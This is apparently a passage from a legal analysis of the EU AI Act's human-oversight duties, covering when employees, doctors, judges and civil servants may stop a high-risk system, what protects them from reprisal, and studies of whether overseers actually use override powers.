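The answers below assume that the company is in Germany and that Article 26 already applies to the software. Until December 2027, the officer would have to rely mainly on equality and data protection law, and the manager's position would be stronger.

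| What happens | Who prevails for now | How sure this is |
|---|---|---|
| The officer overrides one rejection | The officer over the software, the manager over the shortlist | Fairly sure |
| The officer stops the software under the company's procedure | The officer, until management validly ends the stop | Sure that the officer did nothing wrong |
| The officer stops it outside the procedure | Usually the manager | Unsure; depends on whether the procedure allowed a timely stop |
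| The manager restarts it or appoints another overseer | The manager, unless the restart is unlawful | Nearly certain for the replacement, less so for the restart |
| The manager forbids any stop in advance | The officer, if nobody else can stop the software in time | Moderately sure; depends on how courts read "authority" |

#### The officer overrides one rejection

The officer has the authority to override an output, but not to make the final decision on whom to interview. The head of personnel can read the same application, conclude that the candidate lacks a required qualification and tell the officer to send the rejection after all, which is an ordinary instruction about the content of the work.

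The manager does have to make a decision, though, because restoring the software's rejection without looking at the application would risk making it a solely automated decision, which the GDPR generally prohibits. Two German lawyers who usually act for opposing sides come close to agreeing on this in *Die Letztentscheidung muss zwingend ein Mensch treffen* (2026), an interview in the German employment law magazine Arbeit und Arbeitsrecht. Jan Tibor Lelley, a partner in a commercial law firm, stresses that AI may not make the final decision alone. Armin Franzmann, who works only for works councils and trade unions, adds that oversight must be an independent review of substance and not just a plausibility check.

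#### The officer stops the software under the company's procedure

Suppose the company's oversight policy lets the officer halt the software whenever they suspect bias, and requires them to tell the head of personnel the same day. An officer who suspects bias, halts the software and reports it that day has used the authority that Article 26(2) requires and followed the company's policy. The company has no basis for a disciplinary warning, even if the suspicion proves wrong.

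Employment law partly protects the officer. According to the Bundesarbeitsgericht, an instruction remains in force, and binds the employer too, until the employer replaces it with another valid one. The head of personnel therefore cannot treat a stop as misconduct if it was authorised at the time, but can normally change the policy for future stops.

A manager cannot order the system switched back on against a procedure set out in a works agreement, because works agreements limit the employer's right of direction. Lelley notes that works councils have a compulsory say in software that could monitor employees' behaviour or performance, in which he includes recruitment tools. Franzmann wants the resulting agreements to settle which functions the company may use and how often it must review them. He does not think the works council has a veto over AI systems, since a conciliation board decides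 if the two sides cannot agree. But once an agreement gives the overseer the right to stop the software, the head of personnel has to respect it.

#### The officer stops it outside the procedure

Now suppose the policy requires approval from the head of IT. The officer notices the pattern at six in the evening, cannot reach anyone and stops the software before the rejection emails go out at midnight.

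The Act allows an approval requirement if approval can come in time to prevent harm. If someone was on call and the officer did not try to reach them, the officer broke a valid rule, and the company may issue a warning. Dismissal without notice for a first offence would be hard to justify because milder responses come first. If nobody was on call, the procedure itself probably fell short of Article 26(2), so the officer has a good argument that it did not bind them that evening. But the officer would bear the risk of being wrong, and a court might think they should have held back the emails and left the software running.

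The manager can therefore usually switch the system back on after an unauthorised stop, but cannot ignore what the officer found. The duty to suspend depends on the rejection figures, whether or not the officer had permission to act on them.

This answer is the least certain of the five because it depends heavily on the facts. It would differ for an insulin pump that delivered a dangerous dose, since few courts would fault a nurse for stopping the pump without the required signature.

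#### The manager restarts the software or assigns another overseer

If the head of personnel logs in and restarts the software, the officer has no order to refuse. The Act does not require the officer's consent for this, and employment law gives employees no general right to prevent a manager from operating the company's equipment. The officer can object in writing and complain to the market surveillance authority. Locking the manager out would be much riskier, because the officer would then have to justify actively interfering with the business.

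The right to refuse matters if the manager orders the officer to restart the software. If the officer's figures point to discrimination and the manager replies only that the deadline is Friday, the order is probably unlawful and the officer may refuse it. If someone has since checked the figures and found a lawful explanation, the order is probably valid. In less clear cases, such as when the manager has a plausible but untested explanation, a cautious officer might ask for the order in writing and offer to screen the applications by hand in the meantime.

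The company may instead assign the oversight to a colleague, and its legal position is strong if it does. Article 26(2) lets the deployer choose the overseer. Under German law, the employer's right of direction usually allows it to take one task away from the officer if the contract does not guarantee that task and the remaining work is of equal value. The employer must still act reasonably, and the Dortmund employee won partly because the court thought his employer had done too little to settle the conflict before transferring him.

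A court is unlikely to step in quickly. In *9 Ga 45/17* (2017), a public-sector employee asked the Nuremberg labour court (Arbeitsgericht Nürnberg) for an interim order after being transferred to another post. The court held that a move within the same pay grade is not obviously unlawful. It also thought an interim order unnecessary, because an employee does not have to follow an unreasonable instruction even provisionally. This leaves the overseer to decide alone whether to refuse, with the risk that a court later disagrees.

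French employees also face a risk if they refuse a transfer. In *Soc. 20 juin 2012, n° 10-28.516*, an employee had refused a new post, and the appeal court had found gross misconduct and denied him notice pay and severance. The Cour de cassation overturned that part of the judgment because such a refusal is not gross misconduct on its own. The employee could claim both payments again but did not get the job back.

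The new overseer must have the competence, training and authority that the role requires. A colleague who was appointed an hour ago and has never used the software does not qualify, and restarting the system under that person's oversight would breach Article 26(2). The company must also still respond to the findings in the replaced officer's note.

#### The manager forbids any stop in advance

In the last version, the head of personnel tells the officer at the start of the hiring round never to stop the software. If nobody else can stop it in time, this order breaches Article 26(2).

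This ban is easier to challenge than an order to restart the software, because the officer can show that it is unlawful without proving discrimination. A German court that reads Article 26(2) as setting a minimum should conclude that the ban does not bind the officer, so stopping the software for a documented reason would not be insubordination.

There are two reasons for doubt. A court might treat the officer's authority as something the employer can take back. The ban may also be lawful if someone else with the right training, such as a second overseer in another department, can stop the software at any time.

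The practical difficulty is proving that the order was given, because German law does not require instructions to be in writing and a manager is unlikely to put this one in an email. An officer who writes to the manager to confirm the order as they understood it will at least have a dated record.

### Doctors and judges

Some overseers can reject an instruction because of their profession, without having to show that it breaks the AI Act. Doctors are the main example. In medical practice, the medical professional and the AI overseer are often the same person, according to a press release on the German science news service idw.

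The German Medical Association's model professional code, which the regional medical chambers turn into binding rules, forbids doctors to take instructions from non-doctors on medical decisions. France's public health code is stricter in one respect, since it bars doctors from letting any employer, including another doctor, limit their professional independence.

Germany bars non-doctors from giving doctors instructions on medical decisions. If a doctor stops a patient's automatic insulin dosing because the readings look wrong, a hospital administrator may not order the doctor to turn it back on. Article 26(3) of the AI Act leaves such national rules intact. The answer is less clear if the order comes from a senior physician, because the German rule doesn't cover instructions from other doctors and a head of department is normally responsible for treatment on the ward. French law gives an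 employed doctor a better argument for refusing a senior physician's order, although it does not abolish medical hierarchy.

This independence covers only the treatment of patients. It lets a radiologist disregard an image-analysis tool's findings on a scan, but does not let them shut the tool down for every other department. Much like the personnel officer, the radiologist can do that only if the hospital has given them the authority.

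Judges have a firmer guarantee than the personnel officer. Annex III of the AI Act also lists AI systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to a case. Under Article 97 of Germany's constitution, judges are independent and subject only to the law. A court president who ordered a judge to follow such a system's suggestion, or to stop overriding it, would violate the constitution, whatever "authority" means in Article 26(2). Judges who believe that official supervision impairs their independence can also go to a special court for judges, which the personnel officer cannot do.

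However, a judge's independence covers only the judge's own cases. The court administration can presumably keep the research software running for other judges or replace it with another product, as long as no judge has to adopt the results.

### Civil servants

Public offices will use many high-risk systems, for example to assess benefit claims. The systems' overseers may be civil servants, who have a stricter duty to obey than private employees but also a formal way to object.

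In Germany, section 36 of the Civil Servants Status Act, which covers state and local officials, makes each official personally responsible for the lawfulness of what they do. An official who doubts that an order is lawful must raise this with their direct superior without delay. If the superior upholds the order and the doubts remain, the official must go to the next superior up. If that person confirms the order, which they must do in writing if asked, the official has to carry it out and is no longer personally responsible for it.

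A benefits official who has stopped a system and objected twice to restarting it must therefore normally switch it back on, even if the order later turns out to be unlawful. The official runs much less risk than a private employee, who may refuse an unlawful order but risks losing their job if they have misjudged the law.

The objection is still useful under the AI Act because it gives two levels of management the reasons for the stop. The authority can then hardly claim that it had no reason to consider that the system presented a risk.

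Officials must not carry out even a confirmed order if it violates human dignity, or if they can recognise that the conduct would be a criminal or administrative offence. An order to run a benefits system that produces unequal results will rarely violate human dignity. It is harder to judge whether carrying it out would be an offence, because the Act makes breaches of Article 26 punishable by fines but leaves member states to decide how far those fines apply to public authorities. Guttenberg and colleagues do not think a state can exempt its authorities entirely. Even so, the fine would fall on the authority, and it is doubtful whether an official who carried out the order would be committing an offence.

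French public servants may refuse an order only if it is both manifestly unlawful and likely to seriously damage a public interest. A disputed statistical pattern would probably not be enough to show that an order is manifestly unlawful.

Public offices also employ many people who are not civil servants. In Germany, they work under employment contracts, so the rules on private employees' right to refuse apply to them. A civil servant and a contract employee who oversee the same system may therefore have to respond differently to the same order to restart it.

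## What protects an overseer who stops the system

An overseer who is right to stop a system can still receive a warning, lose the oversight role or lose their job. The AI Act has no clause forbidding employers to respond in this way, and the July 2026 amendments, which Osborne Clarke marks in its copy of the Act, did not add one. By contrast, Article 60(5) allows people who take part in real-world tests of an AI system to withdraw "without any resulting detriment".

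Yusifli (2025) argues in *Labour Rights and the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Act's product safety approach does not adequately address employers' power over employees. Yusifli focuses mainly on workers managed by AI systems, but the criticism applies equally to overseers.

Overseers therefore have to rely on other laws, each of which covers a different act and has its own conditions.

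| Protection | Act it covers | Main conditions | What the overseer must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Directive | Reporting a breach | Reasonable grounds and a recognised channel | The report and the disadvantage |
| Workplace safety directive, Article 8(5) | Acting against a serious and imminent danger | Superior cannot be reached; no carelessness | Depends on national law |
| Equality law | Opposing discrimination or supporting its victim | Discrimination on a protected ground, such as sex | In Germany, facts that suggest a link to the penalty |
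| German ban on reprisals | Lawfully using a right | The right must exist | That this was the main reason for the penalty |
| German dismissal law | Any conduct that leads to dismissal | Over six months' service and over ten employees | Little; the employer must prove its reasons |

### Reporting a breach

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act (Springlex, *Article 87 Reporting of infringements and protection of reporting persons*, 2024). The directive (European Union, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, 2019) covers civil servants and the self-employed as well as ordinary employees, so a freelance overseer could also use it.

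An overseer's protection depends on where they report the breach. They can use the company's internal reporting channel, which companies with 50 or more workers must have, or go straight to the competent national authority. Going public is protected only in limited cases, such as when the authority has not acted in time or the breach may be an imminent danger to the public interest.

An email to the head of personnel may not be enough to protect the officer. The directive defines internal reporting broadly, as communicating information on breaches within an organisation, but it protects only internal reports made "in accordance with Article 7", which refers to the official channels and procedures. If the officer tells only their manager why they stopped the software, the company could argue that they never made a protected report. Sending a copy to the official channel avoids this argument.

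The officer can be wrong about the breach, but they need "reasonable grounds to believe" that the information was true when they reported it and that it fell within the directive's scope. Their rejection figures would give them reasonable grounds to suspect a problem, even if the company later found a lawful explanation. Member states must set penalties for people who knowingly report false information.

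The EU Whistleblower Directive forbids many reprisals besides dismissal, including reprimands, poor performance assessments and transfers of duties. The ban on transfers matters because the AI Act lets the company choose its overseers. If the company gives an overseer's role to a colleague because the overseer reported a breach, that is retaliation, although the company could lawfully make the same change for other reasons.

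The directive's most useful feature for the officer is its rule on proof. The officer has to show only that they made a report and suffered a disadvantage. The court must then presume that the company retaliated, and the company has to prove that it had "duly justified grounds". The officer can also seek interim relief while the case is pending, and the company cannot use the employment contract to remove any of these rights.

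### Why a report does not cover the stop

The directive defines a report as an "oral or written communication of information on breaches", so pressing a stop button is not a report. Article 21(4) leaves liability for acts that are "not necessary for revealing a breach" to other EU or national law. The officer will rarely need to stop the software to reveal a breach, because they can send the rejection figures to the authority while it is still running.

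Suppose the officer stops the software on Monday without the approval that company policy requires, and reports the suspected breach on Tuesday. On Friday, the company dismisses the officer. The presumption of retaliation applies, but the company will reply that the unauthorised stop was the reason. If it proves this, and the stop was serious enough to justify dismissal under national law, the directive does not protect the officer from dismissal.

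The company may find this difficult to prove. If a colleague once stopped the software without approval, reported nothing and received only a reminder of the rules, a court would have good reason to doubt the company's explanation. The report therefore makes the dismissal harder to defend, although it does not make the stop lawful. The report helps the officer less if the company had started disciplinary proceedings before the officer sent it, since the company could then show that something else had prompted the proceedings.

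### Reports made before the high-risk duties apply

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 has extended the Whistleblower Directive's protection to reports about the AI Act. Before then, the directive did not automatically cover such reports, according to a European Commission clarification described in eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The directive works through national law, however, and artificialintelligenceact.eu warns that some member states may be late in extending their rules to the AI Act. An overseer in one of those countries would have to persuade a court to interpret national law in line with Article 87.

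The duties in Article 26 do not apply to recruitment software until December 2027. The directive defines a breach as an act or omission that is unlawful or defeats the purpose of the rules. A company that gives the overseer of such software no authority in early 2027 is not yet breaking Article 26, so the directive probably does not protect a report that complains only about this.

The answer changes as the deadline approaches, because the directive also covers potential breaches that are "very likely to occur". If the head of personnel announces in November 2027 that nobody will be allowed to stop the software after the rules take effect, the officer can plausibly report this as a potential breach.

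AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, notes that insiders may already have protection if their concern also falls under another EU law within the directive's scope. That scope includes data protection, so if the recruitment software rejects applicants without any real human involvement, the officer can report a possible GDPR breach now. It does not include equality law, so protection for a report that alleges only discrimination against women depends on whether the member state has extended its own law.

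The reasonable-grounds test could also help overseers after December 2027. Some software on the market before that deadline will stay outside the Act, and a personnel officer is unlikely to know when the provider sold its first copy. The test covers the directive's scope as well as the facts, so an officer who reasonably believed that Article 26 applied should keep their protection, although no court has confirmed this.

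The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports, but it is for people with a professional connection to providers of general-purpose AI models or of systems that the AI Office supervises. The personnel officer would normally report to a national authority instead. Article 85 of the AI Act, which covers complaints, does not protect against retaliation, so the authority's official whistleblowing channel is safer.

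### Stopping a system that could injure someone

EU workplace safety law protects some overseers from being disadvantaged for stopping a system. Article 8(5) of the *Council Directive of 12 June 1989* requires employers to ensure that workers who cannot contact their immediate superior can take "appropriate steps" against a serious and imminent danger to themselves or other people. Which steps are appropriate depends on the worker's knowledge and the technical means available. Employers may not disadvantage workers for taking these steps unless the workers acted carelessly or negligently.

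This rule fits well when a warehouse worker stops an AI-controlled robot as it drives towards a colleague. It fits equally well when a nurse pauses a smart insulin pump that is about to deliver a dangerous dose and the doctor in charge does not answer. Article 8(5) refers to "other persons" without limiting this to colleagues, and Article 13 makes workers responsible for taking care of other people affected by their work. The nurse could cite both articles if the hospital objected that the directive exists to protect workers, not patients.

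Unfair hiring and credit scoring are not dangers in the sense of this directive. Losing a job offer or a loan can do lasting damage, but it does not endanger anyone's physical safety. The midnight deadline for the rejection emails makes the harm imminent, but the harm is still not a safety risk.

Some systems fall between these cases. Software that ranks emergency calls could put a caller with a heart attack at the bottom of the queue. The danger is serious and imminent, but the caller may be miles from the overseer's workplace, and a court would have to decide whether the directive covers danger that far away. Software that gives lorry drivers too little rest creates a serious danger over several weeks, which makes it harder to call the danger imminent on any particular day.

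Article 8(5) applies only when the worker cannot reach a superior, which limits it considerably. If the shift manager answers the phone and decides that the robot should keep running, the worker can no longer rely on that protection. Article 8(4) still protects workers who leave a dangerous area because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger, but leaving does not stop the robot for everyone else.

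Article 8(3)(c) comes closest to a ban on ordering a restart. Employers must not ask workers to resume work while there is still a serious and imminent danger, unless the case is exceptional and the reasons are properly substantiated. But the article does not require the machine to stay off. A manager who clears the area and runs the robot behind a fence is not asking anyone to work in danger.

An overseer could have broader protection as one of the workers whom the employer must designate to help prevent occupational risks. Article 7(2) forbids employers to disadvantage designated workers for this activity, even when there is no emergency and a superior can be reached. A manufacturer could designate the person who oversees its robots. Designating the personnel officer would not help them in a dispute about rejected applicants, because discrimination against applicants is not an occupational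 risk to the company's workers.

The directive has no special rule on proof, and member states may give more protection than it requires. Germany does so in section 9 of its Occupational Safety and Health Act. An employee who acts in such an emergency loses protection only if they took unsuitable measures intentionally or through gross negligence, so they keep it after an ordinary misjudgment.

### Opposing discrimination

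Equality law may help the personnel officer more than safety law does. EU law forbids employers to punish employees for supporting someone who has suffered sex discrimination. The Court of Justice applied this rule in *Hakelbracht* (2019), a case much like the officer's. Tine Vandenbon, who managed a clothing shop in Belgium, recommended a pregnant applicant for a job. The company refused to hire the applicant because of her pregnancy, and Vandenbon objected that this was illegal. The company later dismissed Vandenbon. Belgian law protected only employees who had acted as formal witnesses to a complaint, but the Court held that this was too narrow and that employees who give informal support must also be protected.

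Like Vandenbon, an officer who halts the software because it rejects more women, and says so, is trying to prevent discrimination against applicants. But Vandenbon spoke up for one applicant and did not interfere with the company's systems, so a court could treat the stop either as support for the applicants or as a separate breach of company rules. An officer who objects in writing when stopping the software can at least rely on the objection, which is closer to what Vandenbon did.

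German law eases the burden of proof here too. If the officer produces facts suggesting that the company punished them for objecting, the company has to prove that it did not.

### Dismissal law

Article 30 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives every worker the right to protection against unjustified dismissal, "in accordance with Union law and national laws and practices", but it is unlikely to decide an overseer's case by itself. The Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law, and for this reason the Court of Justice declined in *Poclava* (2015) to assess a one-year probationary period in Spanish employment law. An overseer has a stronger connection to EU law than the worker in *Poclava* had, because Article 26 of the AI Act covers overseers' authority, but the Act has no rule on dismissal for a court to apply.

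In *Association de médiation sociale* (2014), the Court also held that a Charter article on consulting workers, which refers to national laws, was not enough by itself to settle a dispute with a private employer. Article 30 refers to national laws too, so the same probably applies to it. *EU Employment Law and the AI Act* (Pretorius, 2024) criticises the Act for not addressing Article 30, but the criticism concerns people who lose their jobs to AI. Overseers have to rely mainly on national law for protection.

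In Germany, the Dismissal Protection Act (*Kündigungsschutzgesetz*) generally covers employees with more than six months' service in businesses with more than ten employees. To dismiss one of them, the employer needs a reason related to the employee personally, their conduct or the needs of the business, and must prove the facts behind it.

A stop that the company's policy allowed is not a reason to dismiss the officer. After an unauthorised stop, the company would normally have to warn the officer before dismissing them for another. Repeated stops without any plausible reason could eventually justify dismissal.

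The company might instead claim that it is reorganising its personnel department. It would have to show that there was no longer enough work for everyone, although courts do not generally ask whether a reorganisation was sensible. It would also have to choose whom to dismiss from among comparable employees on social grounds, such as length of service and dependants, so it could not simply pick the overseer unless nobody else did comparable work.

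An employee who wins normally keeps their job. But if the court finds that the two sides can no longer be expected to work together, it can end the employment and order the employer to pay compensation, usually up to twelve months' salary. Many cases end in a settlement under which the employee leaves.

Section 612a of the German Civil Code also forbids employers to disadvantage employees for lawfully exercising their rights. It applies from the first day of employment, in companies of any size, and covers warnings and withheld bonuses as well as dismissals. It is unclear whether stopping the software counts as exercising a right. If the officer's authority under Article 26(2) is only delegated by the company, the company can argue that the officer was using the company's power and not a right of their own.

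The argument fails if a works agreement gives the overseer a right to stop the system. It also fails if the company punishes the overseer for something else they were entitled to do, such as refusing an unlawful order to restart the software or complaining to the regulator. Section 612a therefore protects a justified refusal more reliably than the original stop.

The officer has to prove that their use of the right was the main reason for the penalty. This is difficult because employers rarely admit to a reprisal, but a dismissal a few days after they use it can be persuasive evidence. If reprisal was the employer's only motive, the dismissal is void even if the employer could have given a valid reason.

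### Who pays for a mistaken stop

Suppose the officer stops the software for three days and the suspected bias turns out to have a lawful explanation. Meanwhile, the company spends €9,000 on temporary staff to screen applications by hand. The company normally bears this cost. If the officer had permission to stop the software and did so with reasonable care, they did not breach their contract, so the company has no basis for a claim.

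If the officer did breach a duty, German courts limit what they owe according to how much they were at fault:

| Degree of fault | Example | Who normally pays |
|---|---|---|
| Slight negligence | The officer overlooks one explanation in a long report | The company |
| Ordinary negligence | The officer misreads the approval rule | Both, in shares that the court sets |
| Gross negligence | The officer halts the system without looking at any figures | The officer, though courts can reduce the amount |
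| Intent | The officer stops the system to harm the company | The officer |

For ordinary negligence, courts consider factors such as the officer's pay, the risks of the job and whether the company could have insured against the loss. Employers cannot impose stricter liability through the employment contract, and they must prove that the employee was at fault.

Unlike most employees who cause workplace accidents, overseers stop the system on purpose and know that this will cause delay, so an employer could argue that the loss was intentional. Under German law, though, intent in this context has to cover both the breach of duty and the loss, and someone who honestly believes they are allowed to act does not intend a breach. An overseer who thought they had permission would therefore usually be liable only for negligence, if at all. An overseer who knew they did not have permission and accepted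 the loss would be in a much weaker position, unless they had some other justification.

A stop can also harm people outside the company. If a nurse wrongly stops an insulin pump and the patient becomes ill, the patient will usually claim against the hospital. The nurse may be personally liable too, but can require the hospital to cover its share under the rules on employee liability. This right is of little use if the hospital is insolvent and uninsured. The manufacturer may be responsible if the harm occurred because the pump did not halt in a safe state.

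Liability rules differ in other countries and for other types of contract. French employees are financially liable to their employer only for *faute lourde*, which requires intent to harm the employer. German civil servants are liable if they act with intent or gross negligence. Freelance overseers generally do not have an employee's protection, so they should try to agree a limit on their liability before accepting the role.

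### Preparing for a stop

Written authority is the most useful preparation because it affects both whether stopping the system counts as misconduct and whether the overseer is liable. It should specify when the overseer may stop the system without asking, whom they must inform and who may restart it. A works agreement is stronger than a company policy because an individual manager cannot change it.

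Trade unions can help obtain such an agreement. Union Syndicale's *Worker Protection Under The EU AI ACT*, a briefing for staff representatives, warns that the Act does not guarantee an independent or empowered reviewer. It suggests checking whether reviewers have conflicts of interest, enough training and real authority to overturn AI decisions. Its proposed bargaining clauses include a joint committee to review algorithms and access to log files for union-appointed experts. A clause forbidding the employer to discipline an overseer for stopping a system in good faith would fill the gap in Article 26 more directly.

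An overseer who stops a system should record the time, the evidence and the harm they expected if it kept running. They should also record any attempt to reach a superior, because the safety rule in Article 8(5) depends on it. They should explain why a smaller step, such as holding back the rejection emails, would not have been enough. Where possible, the record should use totals instead of applicants' names. The Whistleblower Directive does not excuse someone who commits a separate criminal offence to obtain information.

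The overseer should send a report through the official channel on the same day as the stop. It should describe the suspected breach, not just the stop, and mention any data protection problem as well as the AI Act. The recipient generally has to acknowledge the report within seven days, which gives the overseer evidence of having made it. A company could make reporting easier by having the stop function ask for a reason and forward it to the office that handles internal reports.

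If a German employer dismisses the overseer anyway, the overseer has three weeks from receiving the written notice to bring a claim in the labour court. After that, the dismissal normally stands, even if it was a reprisal.

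## Whether people with the power to override use it

Legal protection helps only overseers who try to stop a system, and people who are free to intervene often don't. The personnel officer might notice that the software rejects applicants with career breaks, but leave it running for fear of the head of personnel. Or the officer might assume the software is right (automation bias) and never look at the rejected applications. A stronger legal power could encourage the officer to act in the first case, but not in the second.

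Article 26's duties do not apply yet, so nobody can have studied overseers working under them. The closest evidence comes from job centres, refineries, hospitals and an experiment with recruiters. Most of it dates from before 2025 and is best read as history, because many of the systems were simple scoring tools and today's are far more capable.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

The most recent evidence comes from Perez, who studied 1,400 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses that goes back to 2003. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded each incident separately. Perez resolved their disagreements under rules fixed in advance and decided the hard cases personally. Perez excluded incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

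In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing interrupted the system. Perez did not count a later apology, lawsuit or software update as a stop, nor a product withdrawal after the harm was complete. Most stops were decisions by a company, a regulator, a court or a platform. Only 32 of the 241 came from a cut-off inside the system.

In 340 of the 972 incidents, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, Perez recorded that a stop would have required either authority that nobody had, to use existing technology or compel its use, or technology that nobody had built.

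| Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Agentic systems, all kinds of harm | 5 | 30 | 14% |

Agentic systems here are those that pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision, including self-driving cars and patrol robots. Discriminatory recruitment software would probably count as causing economic or societal harm, and in cases of such harm the means to stop the system usually existed. The figures for physical harm are of little use for judging insulin pumps, because 42 of the 51 cases of missing technology involved chatbots, vehicles or robots.

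The coding is uncertain. The two models agreed on what had stopped a system in about 80% of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60%. Perez also rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, chosen mostly because they were difficult, and changed the coding of five. The share of incidents attributed to missing authority is large partly because the coding treats deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem. Because the database collects failures, it is unlikely to include a system that someone quietly switched off in time.

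The study shows even less about employees. The 340 unused stops include powers that a company, regulator or court could have used, so 340 is not the number of overseers who failed to stop a system. Perez also did not record whether a manager had obstructed a stop. The figures support the view that a technical stop function is often not enough, but research inside workplaces is needed to find out why a particular employee doesn't use one.

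### Advisers who doubted the system but followed it

The best-documented case is the Polish employment service, where some local managers discouraged or prohibited advisers from overriding an algorithm. The EDPS takes this example from AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by the researcher Jedrzej Niklas about the government's decision to scrap the system. Niklas also co-wrote a 2015 report on the system for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation. The fullest study of the advisers is *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), which uses interviews, documents and statistics. The system ended in 2019 and used a fixed scoring formula, not machine learning.

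The software grouped unemployed people by their scores on 24 items, such as age, education and answers given in an interview. Those in the last group, who faced the greatest difficulties, received little help in practice. Advisers had to justify changing a person's group but not accepting the computer's choice. According to AlgorithmWatch, early statistics indicated that advisers overrode just under 1 in 100 results. Later research put the share below 4%.

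Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that advisers were reluctant to contradict the algorithm even though they were critical of it, so over-trust does not explain their reluctance well. In an official evaluation that AlgorithmWatch cites, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Advisers were reluctant mainly because they lacked time, but they also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The EDPS adds that they had too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override.

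Advisers who overrode the computer left a signed justification on file. If the override turned out to be wrong, they couldn't blame the computer, as they could when they had followed it. That gave them a reason to prefer the computer's answer even without an explicit threat.

But the low override rate probably understates the advisers' influence, because some of them entered answers that would make the software produce the group they wanted. Niklas also found that practice varied widely between offices. The software's output determined the result in some and was only one source of information in others. If the personnel officer used a similar trick, it might rescue one applicant, but it would leave no record of a problem, so the company could keep using the software with no written reason to suspect a risk.

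*How context matters* (2025), a newer study of the same Polish system, criticises earlier research for concentrating on people's mental limitations. It identifies policy, organisational, professional and technological influences on oversight as well. These findings suggest that better legal protection could help some overseers, but they do not separate the effects of fear and workload. An adviser with ten minutes per client might accept the computer's result even if fully protected from dismissal. The advisers could also override only individual classifications, so the case offers no evidence about stopping a whole system.

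An employer can discourage intervention without forbidding it. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and generated debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the EDPS recounts that many passed them on without a proper review, partly because internal policies and performance targets rewarded issuing more notices over issuing accurate ones. A hiring deadline could have a similar effect on the personnel officer, even if the head of personnel never mentions the stop button.

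### Recruiters with nobody to fear

The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), tested what recruiters and bankers do when they can freely reject a system's advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a 2024 conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, appeared in January 2025. The data are from 2023, so the results are older than the report's date suggests.

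The researchers first asked 528 members of the public to act as applicants. To simulate work, the applicants added up numbers for five minutes. To simulate borrowing, they received money, which tripled in value, and decided how much to repay. The researchers then trained models to predict who would perform well. A "generic" model used gender and nationality, among other things, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" model left out both characteristics.

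In the main experiment, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 received advice from the fair system and 477 from the generic one. The researchers warned users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if an applicant they had chosen performed well.

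Participants often rejected the advice. Even when a system graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although following the advice would have earned most of them more money. They were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic one. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the participants' behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

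The overrides did not remove the discrimination. Participants without AI tended to favour women and Germans. Those using the generic system favoured men instead, and Italian applicants also did worse. The fair system removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias. Participants overrode many results, but often to suit their own preferences rather than to correct the system's bias. The number of overrides would therefore be a poor measure of whether the personnel officer was protecting applicants.

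The experiment had no employer, so fear of one can't explain these results. But the participants also weren't overseers in the sense of the AI Act. Nobody had asked them to prevent discrimination, and their pay gave them a reason to use the generic system, which predicted performance more accurately (about 91% against 85% in the hiring task). They saw one pair of applicants at a time, without totals that could reveal a pattern, and they couldn't stop the system. A trained officer with the rejection figures for a whole month might do better.

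The widely repeated finding that staff put their company's interests before fairness comes from interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers from the experiment. They described their role as representing their employer's perspective and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The EDPS reports the finding right after describing "field experiments" with 1,400 professionals, so readers could think it applies to all of them. The experiment took place online, and 13 volunteers are too few to show how common the attitude is.

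Even so, the interviews point to a problem that neither fear nor automation bias explains. An officer who identifies with the company might notice the rejected applicants and know about the authority to stop the software, but decide that filling the posts matters more. Protection from dismissal would not change this officer's mind. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the JRC unit that ran the study, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

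### Workers with an explicit right to stop

Many oil and chemical companies give their staff "stop-work authority", which lets any worker halt a job they consider unsafe. The Chevron refinery in Richmond, California, had such a policy when it caught fire in 2012. The US Chemical Safety Board's 2013 interim report describes workers removing insulation from a leaking pipe while the unit was still running. Some felt unsafe, and some recommended shutting the unit down, but they left the decision to the managers present, and nobody formally used their stop-work authority.

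Chevron's surveys found that employees were less willing in 2010 than in 2008 to use their authority to stop work. The Board gave several reasons why such policies can fail, including the belief that someone more senior should decide, reluctance to delay the work and fear of reprisals. It did not measure how much each mattered at Richmond, and a single accident from 2012 cannot show how often workers stay silent. But these workers had a written right to stop and were themselves in danger. The personnel officer would be protecting strangers from an unfair rejection, so they have less personal reason to defy a manager.

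People also leave stop buttons alone for reasons unrelated to their managers. Perez describes a man who became trapped at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. Passengers walked past for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone was allowed to use, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. The passengers had no employer to fear and no machine's advice to trust, but none of them had been assigned to watch the escalator. Article 26(2) at least avoids this problem by requiring the deployer to assign oversight to particular people.

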